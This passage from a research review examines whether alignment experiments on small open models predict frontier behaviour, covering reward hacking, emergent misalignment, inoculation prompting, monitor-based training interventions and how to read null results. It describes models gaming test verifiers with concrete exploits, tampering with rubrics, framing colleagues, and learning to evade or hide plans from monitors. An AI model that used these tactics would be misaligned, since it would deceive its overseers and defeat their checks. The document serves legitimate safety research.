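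The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and couldn't copy a stronger model's answers. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean across those benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero.

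For each of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues then applied the chosen method to another model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They carried over only the training recipe and trained each larger model afresh. The improvement on a held-out benchmark persisted for all ten faults, and the larger models did better than their untreated versions in almost all of the Petri audits. About three quarters of the agents' methods used the target model's own outputs as training data, which may have helped the recipes adapt.

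Testing against several benchmarks probably also helped. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. The weak-to-strong agents had searched for methods on a single dataset, and Anthropic recommended using several after the disappointing result on Sonnet 4. The August study's results are consistent with that advice, although the study covered different problems and did not retest the earlier methods.

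These models are still much smaller than frontier models. Scaling up a 7-billion-parameter model by a factor of 4.7 gives about 33 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion, about 140 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model, so reaching its size would take more than three successive 4.7-fold increases.

The study also resembles agentic RL less than its list of faults suggests. For reward hacking, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B, which the researchers had not trained to hack. One benchmark tested whether the model would tamper with a grading rubric, and the held-out one used text adventure games in which earning points conflicted with behaving ethically. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks, a limitation Anthropic also acknowledges in its summary. A remedy could therefore pass all these tests and still stop working once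 RL began to reward a hack.

Some remedies may also have made the models less capable. Qwen3.5-2B scored 10 points lower on a set of school maths problems after the chosen remedy for reward hacking. The remedy still passed the capability check, which could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs.

A countermeasure can show a smaller gain on a larger model even if it works equally well at every size. When researchers choose the highest scorer from many methods, part of its lead is probably luck, so it tends to do worse when tested again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own scores, each the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error of 3 points (one standard deviation), the winner would look about 8 points better than it really was.

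The study used a frontier model but didn't test whether remedies found on small models transfer to it. Instead, Claude Sonnet 5 searched directly on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, testing more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. A company that can search a frontier checkpoint this quickly has less need to search on small models first, but outside researchers don't have that option.

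### Inoculation prompting at two scales

Inoculation prompting can work on frontier models but look useless on a small one. It tells a model during training that hacking is permitted. Hacking against instructions may teach a model that it is the kind of model that breaks rules, and hacking with permission is less likely to do so. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, in Anthropic's production environments, Claude still learned to hack under such prompts but did not develop the broader misalignment that otherwise followed.

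The UK AI Security Institute tried the same remedy when it rebuilt Anthropic's pipeline for open models. It trained Olmo 7B six times, changing only a sentence in the prompt. The six versions asked the model to hack, permitted hacking, prohibited it, called it misaligned, added something neutral or added nothing. The model learned to hack in every run, and learned soonest when asked to. It disrupted a monitor and framed a colleague most often when the prompt asked for or permitted hacking, contrary to Anthropic's result.

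This is very weak evidence that inoculation prompting backfires. Each prompt had only one run, and results can vary widely between runs by chance, as they did for the two SDF seeds of Olmo 7B. When someone pointed out the conflict with Anthropic's result, the researchers agreed that the low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw a conclusion.

The low rates make countermeasures hard to test, because there is little misalignment to remove. With a comparable prompt and KL penalty, Olmo 7B's highest misalignment rate was 18%, for framing a colleague. If that test had 100 trials, halving the rate would fall just short of statistical significance. All six runs used a KL penalty, which may have kept misalignment low.

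An outside team with only these six runs would have had no reason to recommend inoculation prompting and some reason to avoid it. To test a remedy for emergent misalignment, researchers first need a small model that clearly becomes misaligned without the remedy. Llama-3.3-70B trained on planted documents would have been a better choice than Olmo 7B.

Two experiments can also use the same remedy but define success differently. Wong and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on Qwen3-4B in their LeetCode environment, and checked whether the model would still hack after the special prompt was removed. Some runs hacked little, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that reduced hacking the most also lowered programming performance the most. They didn't test for broader misalignment. Even if inoculation prompting fails to stop a small model hacking, it could still stop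 the hacking from affecting the model's other behaviour.

### Stopping hacks during training

Other countermeasures try to prevent a model from learning to hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested several on Qwen3-4B, with ten seeds for nearly every set-up. A monitor flagged suspected hacks during RL, and training then penalised or excluded those attempts. The researchers counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if the model largely stopped giving correct answers.

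Without a countermeasure, the model hacked in all ten runs on the standard programming problems and in six out of ten on an easier set. With a basic monitor and a penalty, it still hacked in most runs, and its programming performance ended up close to that of the untrained model, well below what training without the loophole achieved. Very strong penalties caused 40% of runs to end with the model giving almost no correct answers. One specialised monitor, trained on hacks from three earlier runs, prevented hacking when the researchers repeated those runs. It also suppressed hacking with new seeds, but the model began to learn to evade it.

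*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier version of the work, had more encouraging results. Its best methods kept performance comparable to training without the loophole. Its LeetCode experiments used three seeds and 200 steps, while the later study used ten seeds, 400 steps, and different monitors. A countermeasure that fails in one run out of five would still succeed in three out of three runs about half the time. Researchers therefore need to establish that a countermeasure works reliably on the small model before asking whether it transfers to a larger one.

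The later study also tested whether its lessons from programming applied to two other tasks. The researchers made the monitors more sensitive, used easier training examples, and changed either the monitor or what happened to flagged attempts. The table compares the results with training without a monitor.

| Task and what the monitor examined | Change in hacking rate | Effect on performance or accuracy |
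|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, internal activity | −22.4 points | Performance fell by 1.2 points |
| Medical chat, written answers | −23.2 points | No effect on performance |
| Biographies, internal activity | −9 points | Correct facts stayed at 11% |
| Biographies, written answers | −86.2 points | Correct facts rose from 11% to 32% |

The medical results are impressive, but the same approach barely helped in one version of the biography task, where using easier examples and leaving out flagged attempts made the hacking slightly worse. Training with a better-balanced reward produced 49% correct facts, more than training with even the successful biography monitor. The researchers conclude that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance, although the second medical result came close. Results varied between tasks even though all these experiments used the same small model,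 so a developer can't assume that a remedy will transfer to a new task, let alone to a new task and a much larger model.

The language models that checked the written answers had at least 235 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as the model they were monitoring. More capable monitors generally held up better during RL, even though all of them had performed similarly on a fixed set of examples beforehand. A frontier company may lack this advantage, because when it trains its most capable model, it can't use a monitor that is far more capable.

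Models at both scales can learn to evade monitoring. The small model often did so, and Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that penalising a frontier model for what it wrote in its reasoning could make it hide its plans while it continued to hack. Small models may be more useful for finding how a countermeasure fails than for showing that it will succeed. If a 4-billion-parameter model can learn to evade a monitor, a more capable model probably can too.

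### A candidate, a ranking or a prediction?

Success on a small model is a good reason to test a countermeasure on a larger one. Suppose 5 of every 100 ideas would work on a frontier model, and small-model tests pass 80% of those 5 and 20% of the other 95. Then 23 ideas would pass, and 4 of them would work on the frontier model. An idea that passed would have about a 17% chance of working, up from 5%. Testing only the ideas that passed would save a developer many expensive experiments, but most of those ideas would still fail. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

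There is much less evidence that the best countermeasure on a small model will also be the best on a frontier model. Chen and colleagues chose one method for each fault and tested only that method on a larger model. It worked better than no treatment, but it might not have beaten the methods they didn't test there. The ranking of methods may carry over to larger models better when the methods change the reward itself, as it did in Yao and colleagues' experiment, though only up to 32 billion parameters.

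Developers can't yet predict from small-model results how much a countermeasure will help a frontier model. In Anthropic's one direct attempt, a method that reached a PGR of 0.78 on small models produced a gain on a frontier model too small to distinguish from noise. The August study tested models only up to 4.7 times larger than its small ones. Developers therefore still have to test a countermeasure on the frontier model before relying on it.

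Anthropic could measure how well small-model results predict frontier results by applying a dozen of its small-model countermeasures to the Opus 4.8 checkpoint. It should include some that did badly on small models, because otherwise it can't tell how many of the countermeasures it rejected would have worked on a frontier model.

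## What does a null result from a small model show?

A null result means that the behaviour researchers looked for did not appear. A null result from a small model doesn't show that frontier training wouldn't produce the behaviour. The small model may have behaved well for reasons that wouldn't hold for a larger one, and sometimes the experiment itself is flawed. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, published a null result of this kind, and its later experiments help to explain it.

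### The djinn project

EleutherAI built a testing environment called djinn to study how models learn to reward hack. The first version had about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own deliberately faulty verifier (the program that checks an answer), and a secure verifier checked the same answers for comparison. The easiest exploits required little more than putting a particular string in a comment. In one of the harder ones, the verifier computed the expected output from the same inputs it had passed to the model's code, so the code could swap those inputs for ones with a known answer. Every problem description contained a hint disguised as a specification, log or error message, and a model could in principle work out the exploit from it.

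The researchers trained mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried single answers and several turns with feedback, different mixtures of exploits, and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks, and the researchers considered such a prompt too unlike ordinary training to be useful. They measured hacking by the reward gap, the faulty verifier's reward minus the secure one's. In the run they published, the gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs, which some faulty verifiers accepted because they ran too few tests.

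EleutherAI then turned to supervised fine-tuning. It trained four models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Two of the models make the useful comparison:

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when told to look | Exploits found when not told |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | About 35% | Under 5% |

The two models were equally able to find new exploits, but only gpt-oss-20b often used them without being asked. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen models' lower tendency to do so made them slow to learn hacking under RL. If so, the null result was partly due to the choice of Qwen, and a team that had started with gpt-oss might have reported the opposite.

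But the model family can't be the whole explanation, because in *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned to hack within about 100 steps in every run that had no countermeasure. A single trick worked on every problem there, whereas each faulty verifier in djinn accepted only its own type of exploit, so success on one problem helped little on most others. EleutherAI planned the obvious comparison, training gpt-oss-20b with RL, but never completed it. Its later work used SFT instead, partly because of persistent software problems.

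*qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a modified Qwen3-8B built on EleutherAI's computers in August 2026, shows how easily the result could have been different. It was trained with SDF on the UK AI Security Institute's invented documents about reward hacking and nearly 3,000 more about djinn's exploits, then trained further to restore its ability to chat and write code. Under GRPO, it was hacking almost all the time within tens of steps on problem sets rich in three exploits it already tended to produce, but not on sets where those exploits were rare. The model's description gives no matching result for the original Qwen3-8B, so the documents and the choice of problems could each explain much of the hacking.

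### Five explanations of a null

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The model couldn't do it | Tell the model to do it |
| The model never tried it | Count attempts before training and early in it |
| Training stopped too early | Extend the run |
| The test missed it | Plant known cases and see whether the test catches them |
| The behaviour is absent | Rule out the other four |

Inability is the easiest explanation to check. When told to hack, the original Qwen3-8B produced a working exploit in 0.9% of its answers to djinn problems, and the modified version in 2.1%. Both rates are low, but in *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B hacked in only 0.09% of its answers before RL, and that was enough for it to learn to hack during RL. Inability therefore explains at most part of djinn's null result. The invented documents also described more roundabout exploits, which the modified model still didn't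 produce. When a small model can't do something even on request, its good behaviour in training is almost no evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the clearest case of a model that hardly ever tried an exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. These judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers matched any of 14 patterns of this kind. Three training runs against the judge that was easiest to fool then showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

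Lyu and colleagues could explain this null with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

With 256 answers per step, and if the judge accepted every instance, all 14 patterns together would have received about 0.03 rewards per step, or 8 in the whole run. In other runs, each pattern that spread had first received between 234 and 804 rewards. At the starting rate, 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps, so a run of 600 steps would very probably also have given a null result.

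The researchers then added the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data so that it would produce them more often. Exploitation followed in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems but in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, even though some patterns initially earned as many as nine rewards per step on the easy ones. GRPO gives a hack little advantage when honest answers also succeed, so testing only easy problems would have produced a null result for a different reason.

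A count of zero exploits may only mean that the sample was too small. In its later work, EleutherAI followed gpt-oss-20b through SFT on exploits. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts contained two exploits. Four types of exploit didn't appear until checkpoint 25, but by the last checkpoint the model was using them in 44% of its attempts. Searching the model's reasoning for plans to cheat wouldn't have helped much either, because 62.5% of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15 came with no mention of words such as "exploit" or "bypass" and looked more like accidents.

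The researchers also tried to estimate exploit rates too low to measure by counting. They began the model's reasoning with text that tended to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text on its own. Early in training, the estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low. The trend in the estimates was more useful, since it perfectly separated the exploits that later became common from those that didn't. But there were only 16 cases, and most of the separation was between a model trained on exploits and models trained on something else.

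Extending a run helps most when the behaviour is already growing. Djinn's reward gap was rising slowly, so the published run seems to have ended partway through an increase, although the buggy honest programs make it hard to tell. If the rate is flat because the model almost never tries the hack, raising the starting rate usually takes less compute than adding steps.

Djinn has a good safeguard against tests that miss hacks. EleutherAI's *Djinn* (2025), the software's guide, explains that each problem comes with a working exploit, which the faulty verifier must accept and the secure one must reject. This shows that the verifiers can detect a hack, but not that the training procedure can produce one. Lyu and colleagues also tested the training procedure, using a judge that accepted any answer written outside the required box. The model was exploiting this flaw by step 150, so their software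 could both reinforce a hack and record it. Neither check covers hacks that nobody thought to plant.

Once the other explanations have been ruled out, it is reasonable to conclude that the behaviour is absent in that model, under that type and length of training. They were not ruled out for Djinn's null result. The most likely explanation is that the Qwen models seldom tried an exploit unprompted, and that what they learned from one exploit didn't carry over to the next.

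### Counting runs instead of rollouts

A team that trains a model three times, with 102,400 rollouts per run, and sees no hacks can treat the 307,200 rollouts as independent and claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 hack. That bound is a fair description of those three runs, but it is weak evidence about a fourth, because the rollouts in a run all come from the same evolving model. If training reinforces a hack, it can appear in most of that run's later rollouts, while a run where this doesn't happen may have no hacks at all.

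To predict another run, the number that matters is three. If each run has a chance *q* of producing the behaviour, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs with no sign of the behaviour | 95% upper bound on its chance per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
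| 29 | 10% |

Three clean seeds are therefore compatible with a behaviour that appears in most runs. Ten clean seeds, the number *SimHack* used per model for one of its loopholes, would still leave an upper bound of 26% on the rate. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 seeds, which is infeasible for a frontier run but feasible for a small one. At three hours each, 29 repetitions of the experiment in *Steering RL Training* would take under four days.

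The formula applies only to repetitions of one recipe. EleutherAI tried many recipes, but its account doesn't report how many runs, seeds or steps it used, so readcan't calculate a bound for any of them. A claim about open models in general would also require a sample of different models, since 29 seeds of Qwen3-8B can't show how gpt-oss would behave.

### How much should a null change anyone's mind?

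Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that frontier training does or doesn't produce a certain behaviour, and then a small model shows no sign of it. Let *a* be the chance of that null if frontier training does produce the behaviour, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. Starting from even odds:

chance that frontier training has the behaviour, after the null = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.95, the result is 42%, so the null lowers the estimate by only 8 points. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* stays the same, the result is 17%. *b* is below 1 because a small model might misbehave in a way that the frontier model doesn't. A null is informative when *a* is low, meaning the experiment would probably have shown the behaviour if the frontier model had it.

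The value of *a* depends on how likely the small model is to share the frontier model's behaviour and how likely the experiment is to detect it. If the first probability is 50% and the second is 60%, the experiment has a 30% chance of a positive result, so *a* is 0.7. More seeds, longer runs and better tests improve only the second probability. Even a flawless experiment would leave *a* at 0.5 and the estimate at 34%. To get the estimate much lower, researchers would need a stand-in that resembles the frontier model more closely.

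A positive result from the same weak experiment would have been persuasive. It has a 30% chance of occurring if the frontier model has the behaviour and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so it would raise the estimated probability that the model has the behaviour from 50% to 86%. Small models are therefore more useful for showing that a frontier model may have a behaviour than for ruling it out.

Two independent nulls with *a* at 0.7 would lower the estimate from 50% to 35%. But if Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B both fail to hack because of something in their shared training, the second null adds little evidence, and one from a different model family would be more informative.

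These probabilities are judgements, and nobody has measured them for any real pair of models. Writing them down still helps two people who disagree about a null result see whether they disagree about the experiment or about how closely the small model resembles the large one.

### Does safety training survive helpfulness training?

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, first released in March 2026) tests whether training an agent to be more helpful undoes its earlier safety training. Plaut expected that it would, but didn't find that effect. The study used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the agent's tools and another scores the agent for safety and for helpfulness. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how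 much. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it in the records, but after safety training it asked for the amount.

All four models were unsafe to begin with, so Plaut first trained them for safety and then for helpfulness, both times with DPO on pairs of recorded attempts. The measure of interest was the share of the safety gain that survived:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

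On average, 84% survived. The figure for individual models ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%, depending on the training settings.

Two of the explanations for a null result look unlikely here. The models were capable of acting unsafely, since they did so before safety training. The test also seems sensitive enough, since it detected a large change after that training and scored each model with a different evaluator from the one whose scores shaped its training data.

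It is less clear that anything pushed the models back towards unsafe behaviour. DPO learns from recordings, so it could have pushed them that way if the more helpful recordings also tended to be less safe. But helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data (*R*² = 0.01). RL might push much harder in an environment where the unsafe shortcut completes more tasks.

Training may also have stopped too early. The models that went through both stages were still less helpful than those trained for helpfulness alone. Across all the trained models, the more helpful ones tended to be less safe (*R*² = 0.77), so training the two-stage models until they matched the others in helpfulness might have erased much more of the safety gain.

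Plaut acknowledges one version of this worry, that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, and doubts it but hasn't ruled it out. The reverse order offers some reassurance, because safety training in the second stage removed nearly all of the earlier helpfulness gain. This shows that a second round of DPO can overwrite a first, but not that this helpfulness data could do so. Plaut could settle the question by training the safe models on pairs chosen to favour unsafe attempts and checking that safety collapses.

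The study averaged over three seeds, so its figure for these four models on this benchmark is fairly precise. The result is much weaker evidence about other models. Even if the four were a random sample of open models, finding no collapse in any of them would leave a 95% upper bound of 53% on the share of open models in which safety does collapse. Because the study involved no RL, its null result should barely change estimates of what frontier RL does to safety training.

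### The failures nobody publishes

Yudelson and Ivanov's post reported almost no broader misalignment in Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b. One commenter replied that, as far as they knew, a number of earlier private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by using RL to teach models to hack had also failed. Some of these came before Anthropic's paper, the commenter said, and nobody published them because they had failed. The commenter named no teams, models or methods, so nobody can check the claim, but researchers do have less incentive to publish failures.

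Unpublished failures could considerably lower the share of attempts in which misalignment rose after hacking. It rose in two of the four public attempts on open models. If another eight attempts had failed and gone unpublished, the true count would be two out of 12, and the share would fall from 50% to 17%. Eight is a hypothetical number, but that many short projects could easily go unpublished in a field this small.

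How much those failures matter would depend on what went wrong. If the models learned to hack but otherwise stayed well behaved, each failure would be direct evidence against a strong link. If they never learned to hack, as happened in djinn, the failures would not be evidence about the link either way. Readers can't tell which happened from a remark that an experiment "didn't work", which is a good reason to write up even disappointing results.

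Researchers also drop models that don't misbehave. After its null result, EleutherAI moved to gpt-oss because it prioritized getting a model that hacked reliably. That makes sense for testing countermeasures, but if many teams do the same, most published experiments will use models and environments that produce hacking easily, and readers will overestimate how readily RL produces it in general.

### What a report of a null should contain

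Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reported a null result that outside readers can evaluate. Zhang tested whether a model is harmed by training on a real set of programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 problems under two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 per problem. Each version had five seeds and ran for 400 steps.

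Before any of these runs, Zhang registered that a difference of less than 1.5 percentage points on new problems would count as harmless. The model trained on the weaker tests ended 0.20 points behind, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Zhang treated the seed as the unit of analysis and stated that five seeds could not reliably detect a true difference between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. The experiment therefore ruled out a loss of 1.5 points or more, but it could have missed a smaller one.

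The study also showed that the weaker tests gave the model a real opportunity to earn undeserved reward. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with them. On problems that an audit had flagged in advance, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Yet the overall share of such programs barely changed during training, from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. The model therefore received undeserved reward without learning to exploit the weaker tests. A planned extension to 800 steps found no growth either, and the undeserved reward was distributed similarly in two more model families.

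Zhang also reports that the first check of the method for labelling wrong programs failed, as did its replacement. Zhang then examined all 2,821 cases in the main model family instead of a sample.

A report of a null result on reward hacking should also state how often the model hacks when told to, how many samples were drawn before training and how many hacking attempts they contained, and whether the same set-up ever produced a hack when the researchers made one easy. It should list every recipe tried, including the abandoned ones, with the number of seeds and steps for each. Releasing the starting model also helps, because others can then run checks that the first team didn't think of.

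Even a well-reported null result from a small model may not apply to a large one. Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a few hundred steps, and the wrong programs that passed in that study did so by accident. A frontier agent that can read the test files has ways to earn undeserved reward that Zhang's models didn't have.
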